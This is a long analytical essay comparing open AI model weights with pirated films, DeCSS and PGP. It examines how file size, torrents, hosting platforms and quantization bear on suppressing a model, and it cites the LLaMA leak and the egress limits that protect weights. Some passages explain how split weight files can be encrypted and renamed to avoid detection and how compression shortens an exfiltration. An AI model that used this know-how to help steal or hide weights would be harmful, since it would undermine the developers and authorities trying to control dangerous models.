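# AI model weights compared with pirated media and code: what makes them easier or harder to suppress

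## What model weights are, and how earlier digital contraband was fought

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model on a very large body of examples, and they store them as files. Anyone with the files, software to load them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers put the files online for anyone to download.

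A government that wants to take such a model out of circulation faces the same problem that film studios, software companies and US export authorities faced, because digital files can be copied perfectly and almost for free. How much of their experience applies depends on how weights differ from films and programs in size, the hardware they need, how people can alter them, and who can make them.

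### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. Parameters are the weights plus some other learned numbers, so the files of a model "with seven billion parameters" hold about seven billion numbers. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in the output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then uses shorter rounds of training to fit the model to particular purposes and produce the finished set of numbers.

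Inference means using the finished model. Software loads the weights into memory, runs the input through the layers in a long series of multiplications and additions, and returns the result without changing the weights. The developer pays the large cost of training before anyone uses the model, and each question then adds a smaller cost for inference.

A file of weights is as hard to read as a compiled program, but it has no human-readable source code behind it. The numbers come from training, and nobody could reproduce them from an understanding of what they do. The closest equivalent to source code is the training program together with the training data. Running the training again costs roughly as much as the first run, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

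Some developers keep the weights on machines they control and let people use the model through a website or an API, a channel through which other programs send it requests. The user never receives the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weight files. "Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source" because most of these developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that restrict use. A user who breaks the licence may be sued, but the licence places no technical limit on what they can do with the files.

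### Why nobody can recall published weights

Bengio and colleagues state that once a developer has released a model's weights, no one can recall them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the control a developer loses at that point. The developer of a closed model can still update its safety filters after launch, revoke a customer's access, watch for suspicious patterns of use, or shut the system down. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, because every download is a complete working copy that can run without any connection to the developer. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

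The platforms that host models cannot fully stop them from spreading either. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a file, but NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other routes. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central host that can be ordered to remove it.

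The claim concerns only the recall of *every* copy, not how many people go on using a model after a ban or how easily newcomers find it. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told NTIA that even material anyone may download is normally obscure, and that wide availability depends on platforms that help people discover it. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the big platforms significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy that somebody has rehosted or kept. NTIA adds that restrictions work best on models that are not yet in wide circulation.

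### Music and films, cracked programs, banned code

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and colleagues, who were engineers at Microsoft, uses "darknet" for all the means by which people share digital content, from swapped floppy disks to file-sharing services. The word did not have its later association with hidden websites. In the paper's history of music sharing, enforcers repeatedly find a central point and distributors then remove it. Until the mid-1990s friends copied tapes by hand. By 1998 websites were offering large collections of songs, often on university or company machines, and letters from copyright holders soon closed them. Napster, launched in 1999, left the songs on its users' own computers but kept a central index of who had what. The courts ordered it first to block certain searches and then to police its whole network, and users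 left as the list of songs shrank. Gnutella had no central index and no owner, but a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, which gave enforcers a short list of targets.

By the late 1990s, a compressed song was small enough to send over an internet connection, and any home computer could play it. Films were still hard to transfer. Record companies and studios spent heavily to make the originals, but anyone with a disc and a drive could make a pirated copy. Enforcers never had the option of stopping production, because the industry itself made the originals and enforcement was meant to let it keep selling them.

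Sellers of commercial software tried to prevent copying with digital rights management, or DRM, which uses technical controls to enforce the terms of a licence. The usual method was to tie the program to one machine. At start-up the program read an identifying number from the computer, such as the address of its network card, or looked for a small plug-in device, and it refused to run if it found the wrong one. A cracker could make the computer report a false number, or could find the check inside the program and remove it. Biddle and colleagues observed that every software copy-protection system in use up to then had been broken. They also asked whether one break would open the program for everyone, a weakness they called "break once, break everywhere". Discussing their paper, the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) argued that where people share files widely, a single unlocked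 copy serves every would-be infringer, so the protection has to be perfect. Once a few skilled people had removed the protection, everyone else needed only to download the program, which ran on the same ordinary computers as the paid version. Much of the market was saved by the caution of business customers, who, as Biddle and colleagues noted, mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks.

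Banned code is itself a tool. The studios scrambled the films on DVDs with a system called CSS, and licensed players carried secret keys that unscrambled them. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), a federal appeals ruling from the Second Circuit, a Norwegian teenager named Jon Johansen and two people he had met online took apart a licensed player in September 1999 and extracted its keys. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, which copied an unscrambled film to the user's hard drive. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites were posting the program. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, which only partly worked, and then sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers. They won an injunction that barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, and the appeals court upheld it. By then there was little left for the injunction to protect, since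 Corley had taken the program down in early 2000 and his site's list of other places to get it had grown to nearly five hundred by that July. Meanwhile, people put the code on T-shirts, and programmers competed to write the shortest equivalent. Smith's *Tiny C code bests seven-line DVD decoder* reported one of 472 bytes and then another of 442, about five lines of print.

PGP, or Pretty Good Privacy, was a program for encrypting email, and the United States treated exports of strong encryption software much like exports of arms. Philip Zimmermann, its author, gave it away because he wanted it widely used before a proposed law could ban it. In 1993 a federal grand jury in San Jose opened a criminal investigation into its spread around the world, according to Stay's *Cryptic Controversy* (1997). The export rules had a gap for printed matter, though. The State Department let one cryptography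 textbook leave the country freely but classed a floppy disk containing the same code as a defence article. Zimmermann published all of PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists bought a newer version in 12 printed volumes totalling 6,000 pages, took them to Norway and scanned them back into a working program. The security newsletter Cipher noted at the time that the program was on a University of Oslo website by August 1997.

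Both programs ran on ordinary computers and were started by one person or a small group. More important for the comparison with weights, people could understand, print, retype and rewrite their code. If a court banned one file, the same method could appear in another the next day. Distributors cannot evade a ban on weights this way, because they can copy or alter the weights but cannot rewrite them from memory in five lines.

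### Three assumptions, and which of them weights strain

Biddle and colleagues concluded that file sharing would survive whatever the entertainment industry did, though they expected legal setbacks for any service with a global index. They assumed that any widely distributed object will reach some fraction of its users in a form they can copy, that users will copy an object if they can and it interests them, and that fast channels connect users. If these assumptions hold, one leaked copy is enough to supply everyone who wants it, and copy protection can only delay copying.

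Open weights meet the assumption about copyable copies more fully than any film did, because the developer deliberately releases the unlocked file. Closed weights fall outside the engineers' argument, which expressly excluded military and industrial secrets. By "widely distributed" they meant sold or given to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, whereas a closed model's weights are an industrial secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, though. NTIA cites press coverage of a Meta language model that got out in March 2023, and the reasoning about films applied to that model from then on.

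The assumption about fast channels holds less well for large files. This was true of films in 2002, when most users had telephone modems. The Microsoft engineers thought that only a very determined or price-sensitive person would download a film that rented for a few dollars. They expected home broadband to remove this obstacle, and it did. An enforcer who relies only on the size of weight files is assuming that networks and disks will not catch up again.

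The assumption that users will copy what interests them looks the weakest for weights, at least those of large models. People copied films because they already owned something to play them on. The engineers listed such "ubiquitous" devices among the things a sharing network must have, and in 2002 they could take them for granted. A large model takes up a lot of disk space and is useless to someone who lacks the hardware to run it. That person would sooner use a copy that somebody else runs on rented machines. So a few people would probably copy and host the model for many others, much as Gnutella came to work, and there would be a similarly short list of targets. Small models that run on a laptop spread much more like songs.

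The engineers also relied on a constant supply of new material, though they did not list it. Studios keep making films despite piracy, but very few organisations can make a leading model, and a government may be able to stop some of them from doing so.

### Four stages and two aims

An enforcer can act against a file at four stages: production, hosting and transfer, storage, and use. Most past enforcement targeted hosting and transfer, which include search. Examples are the letters to music websites, the orders against Napster and the Corley injunction. A request that Hugging Face delete a model also targets this stage. Acting at production was not possible for films, and it was too late for DeCSS and PGP, whose authors had finished before anyone objected. For weights, acting at production means stopping a developer from training or publishing a model.

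Storage has been the hardest stage to police. If every public file-sharing service closed, Biddle and colleagues expected people to go back to trading with friends, classmates and relatives, and they could hardly see how anyone would detect encrypted sharing among people who know each other. As for use, a US Senate bill of the time moved towards requiring players to include a detector that would block any film carrying a hidden mark. Biddle and colleagues thought the idea hopeless, because users could replace a software detector, and a hardware detector would be out of date within days in a player its owner expected to keep for years. The use of weights may be easier to police. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests more promising against them than against small models on private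 machines.

Enforcers also have different aims. The record companies needed ordinary customers to stop copying, so the fall of Napster counted as a success even though its former users still had the songs on their disks. Export controls on encryption had to keep the program from every determined foreign user, so a single scanned copy in Oslo meant complete failure. Governments that worry about AI models may have either aim. Making a model hard to find and tedious to run would help a good deal to reduce fake intimate images and routine fraud. It would do little to stop a state weapons programme or a skilled group planning a serious cyberattack, because either needs only one copy and will put up with the tedium.

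The same property of a file can therefore matter much more for one aim than for the other. Most hobbyists cannot afford the rack of expensive chips that some models need, but an intelligence service easily can. Because few organisations can make leading models, a ban that reaches them holds back the next model from both casual and determined users, though it does nothing about copies already in circulation.

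## File size: copying, hosting and hiding the weights

The size of a model's files depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each. At that size, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB, about as much as three or four films. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits it would take up 5.6 TB, but Moonshot trained it to work with weights of about 4 bits, which comes to about 1.4 TB.

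The real download is a little larger, at about 1.56 TB in 96 files, according to two users in a discussion on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page. One of them, the writer of a hardware guide, had first assumed 16-bit weights, but the other pointed out that the files were far too small for that. The extra size comes from the storage format, which adds a shared scaling number for each small group of weights, and from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

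Amazon's Ergo is a cleaner test of the formula because Amazon published the same 1.1 trillion weights at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The formula gives 550 GB, 1.1 TB and 2.2 TB, while the downloads are 626 GB, 1.17 TB and 2.22 TB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. So the formula is almost exact at 16 bits but more than a tenth too low at 4 bits.

### From kilobytes to terabytes

The table compares these models with older contraband. The sizes for the song, film and game are typical round figures. The mid-sized model is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights according to NVIDIA (2026), and its file size is calculated with the formula. The times assume a home connection running at a constant 100 megabits per second.

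| File | Size | Download time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| DeCSS source code | a few kilobytes | under a millisecond |
| Compressed song | 4 MB | a third of a second |
| Compressed film | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| Small open model, 7 billion weights at 16 bits | 14 GB | 19 minutes |
| Large modern game | 100 GB | 2 hours |
| Ergo, 1.1 trillion weights at about 4 bits | 626 GB | 14 hours |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion weights at 16 bits | 1.1 TB | 24 hours |
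| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights at about 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 35 hours |
| Ergo, 1.1 trillion weights at 16 bits | 2.22 TB | 49 hours |

The time to transfer a file, in seconds, is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the line speed in bits per second. K3 is 12.5 trillion bits, so it takes about 125,000 seconds at 100 million bits per second.

Which open release is the largest depends on whether one counts weights or bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* called K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out on 5 November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026) and has the same number of weights, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The two Kimi models therefore share the record by weight count as of early December 2026. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December,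 has fewer than half as many weights, but its 16-bit version is a bigger download than K3.

### What size does to a BitTorrent swarm

BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another. Their software checks each piece against a digital fingerprint, then shares it without waiting for the rest. The people connected are called the swarm, and those with a complete copy are called seeders. A popular film can have thousands of seeders, so losing one has no noticeable effect.

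Many laptops could not hold a 1.56 TB file, and people with large enough disks have a reason to delete it once they lose interest. Sharing it is also slow, because every byte that one member of a swarm downloads has to be uploaded by another, and many home connections upload far more slowly than they download. At 20 megabits per second, a seeder needs a little over seven days to upload one complete copy of K3. Unless some members have faster uploads, the average download will also take about a week, whatever the members' download speeds.

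Suppose that people finish downloading a file at random moments, at an average rate of *r* a week, and that each then shares it for *T* weeks. On average there are *r* × *T* seeders online, and the fraction of time with none is e^(−*rT*). If each seeder stays a week, that fraction is effectively zero for a film with a hundred new seeders a week, under 1 per cent with five, and 37 per cent with one. For a rare file the true fraction is higher, because nobody can finish a download while pieces are missing, so no new seeders arrive. However, people who need days to fetch a file share the pieces they already have during that time, and a swarm without a seeder can survive if its members hold all the pieces between them.

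A missing piece also does more damage to a model than to a film. Someone with 99 per cent of a film can usually watch most of it, but software normally won't load a model's weights if a part is missing. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the pseudonymous uploader GrEarl offers a shrunken copy of K3 in 94 parts and warns users that they need all 94 in the same folder.

### Why size slows copying without stopping it

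All of this is a nuisance for the casual downloader, but much less so for anyone with a little money or patience. K3 fits on a single 2 TB drive, the kind people buy to back up a home computer, and an overnight courier would deliver that drive sooner than a 100-megabit line could transfer the data. On a 1-gigabit line, which many homes and most universities can get, the download takes three and a half hours. A rented server with a 10-gigabit connection needs about 21 minutes, and a user who plans to run the model on rented machines never has to download the files to a home computer.

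File size will probably become less of an obstacle, as it did for films. In 2002, a film compressed to fit on a CD was about 700 MB and took about 28 hours to download over a telephone modem, not much less than the 35 hours K3 takes today on an ordinary broadband line. Models have been growing along with line speeds, so this may happen more slowly than it did for films. But K3 itself will not grow, so it will become easier to move every year, and people can make it smaller, as the GrEarl copy shows.

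Splitting the files helps distributors too. K3's 96 files average about 16 GB each, so a broken transfer means resending only one part, and different people can store different parts. Splitting also makes the weights easier to hide. A host that checks for the fingerprints of known files will find an unaltered copy at once, but anyone can encrypt and rename the parts so that each looks like any other large archive. Encryption cannot hide the volume of data, however. An account that receives 1.56 TB in two days stands out on a home connection, though hardly at all in a data centre.

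People can also keep a model available without being able to run it. GrEarl converted K3 and put 865 GiB (about 929 GB) online without owning hardware that could load it, and a stranger with rented chips later reported that it worked. The page showed 1,182 downloads in a month, but Hugging Face counts each file of this type separately, so with 94 parts that could mean as few as a dozen complete copies. An enforcer who wants to stop ordinary use has nearly succeeded if only a dozen people hold the model. But one who has to deny it to everybody fails if even one holder remains, because that person can start a new swarm or hand over a drive.

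### The LLaMA leak and the Mixtral torrent

Meta's LLaMA showed how little a developer can do once people are sharing its model's weights by torrent. Meta announced the family of four language models, with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence for non-commercial research. On 3 March somebody posted a link to a torrent of all four models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files came to about 235 GB (219 GB in most accounts, which used binary units). People could download the smallest model separately, and at roughly 13 GB it took less than 20 minutes on a 100-megabit line. Another user then proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the torrent link to its instructions to save bandwidth.

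Meta responded to the leak with takedown notices. After receiving one, GitHub disabled llama-dl, a script that downloaded the files from a fast server. The torrent had no host that Meta could notify. Copies that volunteers had converted to another format stayed on Hugging Face for months, and a week after the leak a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had the smallest model running on a laptop. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. By then Meta would have gained little by pursuing the older files.

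Meta had already sent LLaMA's files to many people outside the company, so a single recipient could leak them without a break-in. Their size did not prevent copying, because the smallest model was no bigger than a few films and thousands of enthusiasts wanted it. A leaked K3 would have had a smaller swarm, but it would still have reached any organisation that was looking for it.

Mistral AI has deliberately released models through BitTorrent. On 8 December 2023 it posted a magnet link on the social network X, with no announcement or instructions. A magnet link is a line of text that lets BitTorrent software find the computers sharing a set of files. This one led to Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights and takes up 93 GB at 16 bits per weight. Three days later Mistral published a description of the model and put a copy on Hugging Face, under a licence that lets anyone pass the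 files on. It had introduced its first model through a magnet link that September.

That licence matters to an enforcer as much as the torrent does. Meta could send copyright notices to GitHub because it claimed rights in the files and had not given permission to share them. If a developer has given permission, nobody has grounds for a copyright complaint, and a government that wants the files removed needs a separate law. Ergo's licence also permits redistribution, provided users follow Amazon's acceptable use rules.

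### A few large hosts

Mistral has released weights through a large hosting site as well as by torrent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company put the model's weights on Hugging Face in October 2026. Moonshot and Amazon did the same with K3.1 Pro and Ergo, respectively. A large host gives a developer fast downloads, a search page and a place for documentation, and it bears most of the cost of traffic.

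That cost is the biggest difference between hosting a model and hosting a film. A thousand complete downloads of K3 add up to 1.56 petabytes of outgoing data, compared with 4 terabytes for a thousand downloads of a 4 GB film. At five cents a gigabyte, roughly what the biggest cloud companies list for very large volumes, the K3 traffic would cost about $78,000 and the film traffic $200. Some smaller hosts charge far less, but somebody still has to pay. Hosting costs are already a problem for volunteers. On the page for QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, another shrunken copy of K3, the uploaders ask for donations and complain that storage on Hugging Face is becoming the main bottleneck.

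So an order to Hugging Face would cut off most casual users of a large model if no substitute were ready. But China already has its own platforms. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that domestic platforms such as AtomGit have attracted more than 11 million registered users. Neither government's orders would bind the other country's hosts, so removing a model everywhere would take agreement between states that compete over AI. Hugging Face has been blocked in mainland China since 2023, and developers there get the same files from domestic platforms and mirror sites. But the Chinese government tolerates those platforms, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if it objected to a particular model.

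The best evidence on what users do when a host disappears comes from film piracy. In June 2011, police closed kino.to, the most popular site for streaming pirated films in Germany. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert studied the closure in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), using clickstream data, which record the websites individual people visit. Piracy fell sharply, then recovered as users moved to existing sites and to new ones that soon appeared. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that piracy among kino.to's users fell by about 30 per cent over the four weeks after the closure, while those users' visits to licensed film sites rose by only 2.5 per cent. The market also ended up spread over more sites, with no single dominant target for the next raid.

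That speed of recovery is not a reliable guide for large models. Kino.to was mainly an index of links to films on other companies' servers, most of which kept running after the raid, so a successor needed little more than a new list. A successor to a closed host of large models has to find terabytes of files again and pay to distribute them, and it becomes a conspicuous target if it succeeds. These obstacles don't apply to small models, because a 14 GB file costs about as much to host as a few films, so kino.to is probably a fair guide for them. For models of K3's size, I expect recovery to depend on whether a large company somewhere is willing to keep hosting the files.

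### Size as protection before release

Large files help a developer that keeps its weights closed, because a thief who breaks into the network has to move the whole file out. Legitimate traffic leaving a model's servers is mostly text answers to users, and very little of it is anywhere near that large. Suppose a group of machines writes 1,000 answers at once, each at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each token takes about four bytes. The group sends out 400 kilobytes a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at that rate, moving out a 1.56 TB file takes about 45 days, even if the thief uses the entire allowance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced limits of this kind in May 2025 and gave the size of the weights as the reason they help.

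Without a cap, a thief can stay hidden by copying slowly. Spread over 30 days, the same theft needs only about 5 megabits per second, which nobody would notice in a busy data centre's traffic. With a cap, the thief must either take much longer, which gives the developer more time to find the intrusion, or exceed the limit and set off an alarm.

Limiting network traffic leaves gaps. A large provider serves far more than 1,000 users at a time, so a single company-wide cap would be too loose to help, and each group of machines that holds a copy needs its own. Images, video and backups need a higher cap than text. Developers also routinely copy weights between data centres, and a thief may be able to use that channel. Shrinking the file to the size of GrEarl's copy first would cut the transfer from 45 days to 27. A traffic limit also doesn't stop an employee who can plug in a drive, since one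 that holds 1.56 TB fits in a pocket.

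## Quantization: smaller copies of the same model

GrEarl's copy of K3 keeps every weight of the language model that Moonshot published but takes up 40 per cent less space because of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A quantized copy is a slightly different model that usually behaves much like the original, though how closely depends on the number of bits left and the task.

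### How to round a weight

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, a 4-bit number 16, and a 2-bit number only four. Anyone who quantizes a model has to decide which few values to keep. They divide the weights into small groups, since some parts of a model have much larger weights than others. For each group they choose a scale, which is the gap between one permitted value and the next. They round each weight to the nearest permitted value and store that value's position in the group's list of permitted values as a small whole number. The file also stores the scale and the lowest value for each group. To run the model, software multiplies each whole number by the scale and adds the lowest value, which gives roughly the original weight.

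In a group of eight weights that run from −0.70 to 0.80, each weight can take one of 16 values at 4 bits, spaced 0.10 apart. At 2 bits, it can take one of only four values (−0.70, −0.20, 0.30 and 0.80), spaced 0.50 apart.

| Original | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Error | Stored at 2 bits | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 11 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| −0.17 | 5 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
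| 0.08 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 2 | 0.30 | +0.22 |
| −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 10 | 0.30 | +0.01 | 2 | 0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| −0.36 | 3 | −0.40 | −0.04 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 0 |

The average absolute error is 0.019 at 4 bits and 0.096 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the nearly equal weights 0.02 and 0.08 end up 0.50 apart, while 0.08, 0.29 and 0.43 all become 0.30.

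The scales take up space too, so real formats use groups of more than eight weights. K3's 4-bit format, MXFP4, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, according to *QATFactory* (2026), a paper on software for training quantized models. That makes 4.25 bits per weight. The "2-bit" format that GrEarl used for most of K3 takes 2.625 bits per weight.

Setting the scale by the lowest and highest weights, as in the example, reproduces those two exactly but makes the others less accurate. One unusually large weight can widen the gaps between the available values for its whole group. GrEarl first quantized K3 this way, then made a second version by trying six scales for each small group and keeping the one with the least squared error. The typical error fell from 33 to 28 per cent of the typical size of a weight, and the file size didn't change. Redoing the whole model took 38.5 minutes on rented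 chips and cost less than eight dollars.

Some errors also matter more than others, because an error in a weight is multiplied by the input that weight receives. Uploaders therefore often run sample text through the model, record how large the inputs are, and choose scales that protect the weights with the largest inputs. This step, called calibration, requires running the full model. The calibration described in qtum (2026), another page called *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, took about 11 hours on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. But only one person has to do it for each model, and some uploaders publish their measurements for others to reuse.

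A developer can also do the rounding during training, so that each adjustment to the weights accounts for the rounding error. Moonshot AI did this with K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to a passage of its documentation that a user quoted on the company's download page.

### Mixed precision and missing experts

Few quantized copies use the same number of bits for every weight. K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that stores many blocks of weights, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. In nearly every layer of K3, a router picks 16 of 896 experts. The experts hold about 98 per cent of the weights, so their precision largely determines the file size, and an uploader can store the other weights at higher precision without making the file much larger.

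GrEarl uses 2.6 bits per weight for the experts and 4.5 for most of the layers that every token passes through. The output layer, which produces the final scores for each possible next token, gets 8.5 bits because no later layer can average out its errors. The extra precision accounts for 0.54 GiB of the 865 GiB file. (A GiB, the binary gigabyte that many uploaders use, is about 7 per cent larger than a GB.) GrEarl and qtum both leave the router at 32 bits because rounding its weights could send tokens to the wrong experts.

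Pruning, which means removing some experts altogether, makes the file smaller still. qtum wanted K3 to fit on machines with 512 GB of memory, and rounding alone could not get it below about 525 GiB. During calibration, the router in layer 40 picked the busiest expert 57,948 times and the least used one 52 times. qtum scored each expert by the total strength of the signals passing through it and removed the 64 lowest-scoring experts in every layer. These had carried 0.6 per cent of the total signal in the median layer and at most 2 per cent in any layer. The file shrank from 540 to 503 GiB.

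An expert rarely used on the sample text may still be needed for something the sample barely contained. qtum's sample was 35 per cent code, 30 per cent English and 25 per cent Chinese, and qtum warns that the model silently loses whatever the sample under-represents. For example, the removed experts may include ones that a user writing in Swahili needs.

Weights inside the experts can also be pruned. In *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026) set half of the expert weights in Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to zero and stored the rest at 4 bits. Their copy kept 96 per cent of the original's average score on six standard tests, compared with 82 to 91 per cent for older methods. The tests were mostly short multiple-choice questions, which are the easiest tasks for a compressed model to keep doing well.

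### What smaller copies lose on real tasks

Storing weights at 4 bits usually reduces a model's performance only slightly. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, kept 98 per cent of its average score when the weights in its experts were stored at 4 bits, although its score on school maths problems fell from 85 to 79 per cent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, models that write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Four models of 7 to 32 billion weights attempted 115 programming-contest problems three times each, at 16 bits and then at 4 bits using two methods. The 4-bit files were 3.4 times smaller, and no model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. But even the best model solved only 14 per cent of the problems at 16 bits and about 11 per cent at 4 bits, so the test could have missed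 a modest real loss. The way the models worked did change. At 16 bits, the smallest solved 17 problems at the first attempt, without running its code, and 10 by testing and revising. With one of the 4-bit methods, it solved none at the first attempt and 25 by testing and revising.

Other tests have found larger losses at 4 bits. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues measured losses of 1 to 3 per cent on planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15 per cent on real-world applications.

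Model performance often drops sharply below 3 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool-use tasks in Polish and found little or uneven loss from 8 bits down to 3, and a collapse at 2.

The most detailed evidence on long tasks comes from *NariQ*, in which Kim (2026) developed a new method and tested it on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. One test was DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. Another was AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, which tested shorter reasoning.

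| Bits per weight | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

The 16-bit file also contains the part that handles images, which would add 0.9 GB to each of the other files. The differences between the top three rows are within the test's noise. Kim's results cover only one model, and each agent had one attempt at each DeepSWE task.

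Older copies of the same model did much worse on DeepSWE. A 3-bit copy solved only 29 tasks and a 2.3-bit copy solved 14 or 15, whereas the original solved about 46 in the same series of tests. The 3-bit copy scored 96.9 per cent on AIME, almost as well as the original, so anyone who had tested it only on competition maths would have thought it nearly perfect. These DeepSWE figures come from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models. It used different agent software from Kim's, so its results are only roughly comparable with his.

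Kim attributes the improvement largely to calibration. Many methods calibrate on short web text, but Kim used recordings of the original model working as an agent. Kim counted errors only on the words the model had written, because long file contents and tool outputs would otherwise have outweighed them. Which abilities a copy keeps depends on the calibration data. An early 2-bit version calibrated only on coding sessions scored 77 per cent on AIME, and adding general material raised the score to 86.

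Compression does more harm on long tasks because a model continues from its own output, so one odd choice changes everything after it. In a test on 300 prompts described in Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs*, the company's 1-bit copies of Qwen3.8-27B matched the original's next token about 77 per cent of the time, but matched its next 32 tokens in only about 8 per cent of cases. Different wording isn't necessarily a mistake. But if an agent had to get all 150 steps of a task right, 99.9 per cent reliability at each step would give it an 86 per cent chance of finishing, and 99 per cent would give it only 22 per cent. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the damage.

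Unsloth advised against using these 1-bit copies as agents, warning that they repeat themselves, return empty answers, fail to call tools and retain only general knowledge. The company now reports better results for newer models. In November 2026 its 1-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 65.8 per cent on DeepSWE. The July version of the model had scored 54.4 per cent, according to Unsloth's guide to DeepSeek-V4. Both figures come from Unsloth, which promotes its own copies, and the tests may have used different settings, but a heavily compressed new model may well beat an older one.

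### Kimi K3 below 4 bits

Converting a 16-bit model to 4 bits normally shrinks it to about a quarter of its size. It saves almost nothing with Kimi K3, whose weights are already at 4 bits. In *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* (2026), Unsloth lists a lossless conversion at 1,560 GB and a 4-bit one at 1,510 GB. The uploader AtomicChat made an 8-bit version of about 2,955 GB, nearly twice the size of the original, as a starting point for smaller ones.

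File size only shrinks substantially below 4 bits per weight. Unsloth's smallest copy is 594 GB, or about 1.7 bits per weight (594 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 2.8 trillion weights). Formats this small store several weights together as one entry from a fixed list of patterns.

To judge such copies, uploaders mostly use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. The model reads the text and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then:

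perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A score of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half. The table shows two separate tests.

| Copy of K3 | Size | Bits per weight | Perplexity, qtum's test | Perplexity, Unsloth's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless conversion | 1,560 GB (1,454 GiB) | 4.5 | 1.345 | 1.458 |
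| GrEarl, 2-bit | 929 GB (865 GiB) | 2.7 | – | – |
| Unsloth, 2-bit | 861 GB (802 GiB) | 2.5 | – | 1.736 |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 594 GB (553 GiB) | 1.7 | 1.882 | 2.579 |
| qtum, 1-bit | 579 GB (540 GiB) | 1.7 | 1.919 | – |
| qtum, 1-bit, 832 of 896 experts | 540 GB (503 GiB) | 1.7 | 1.963 | – |

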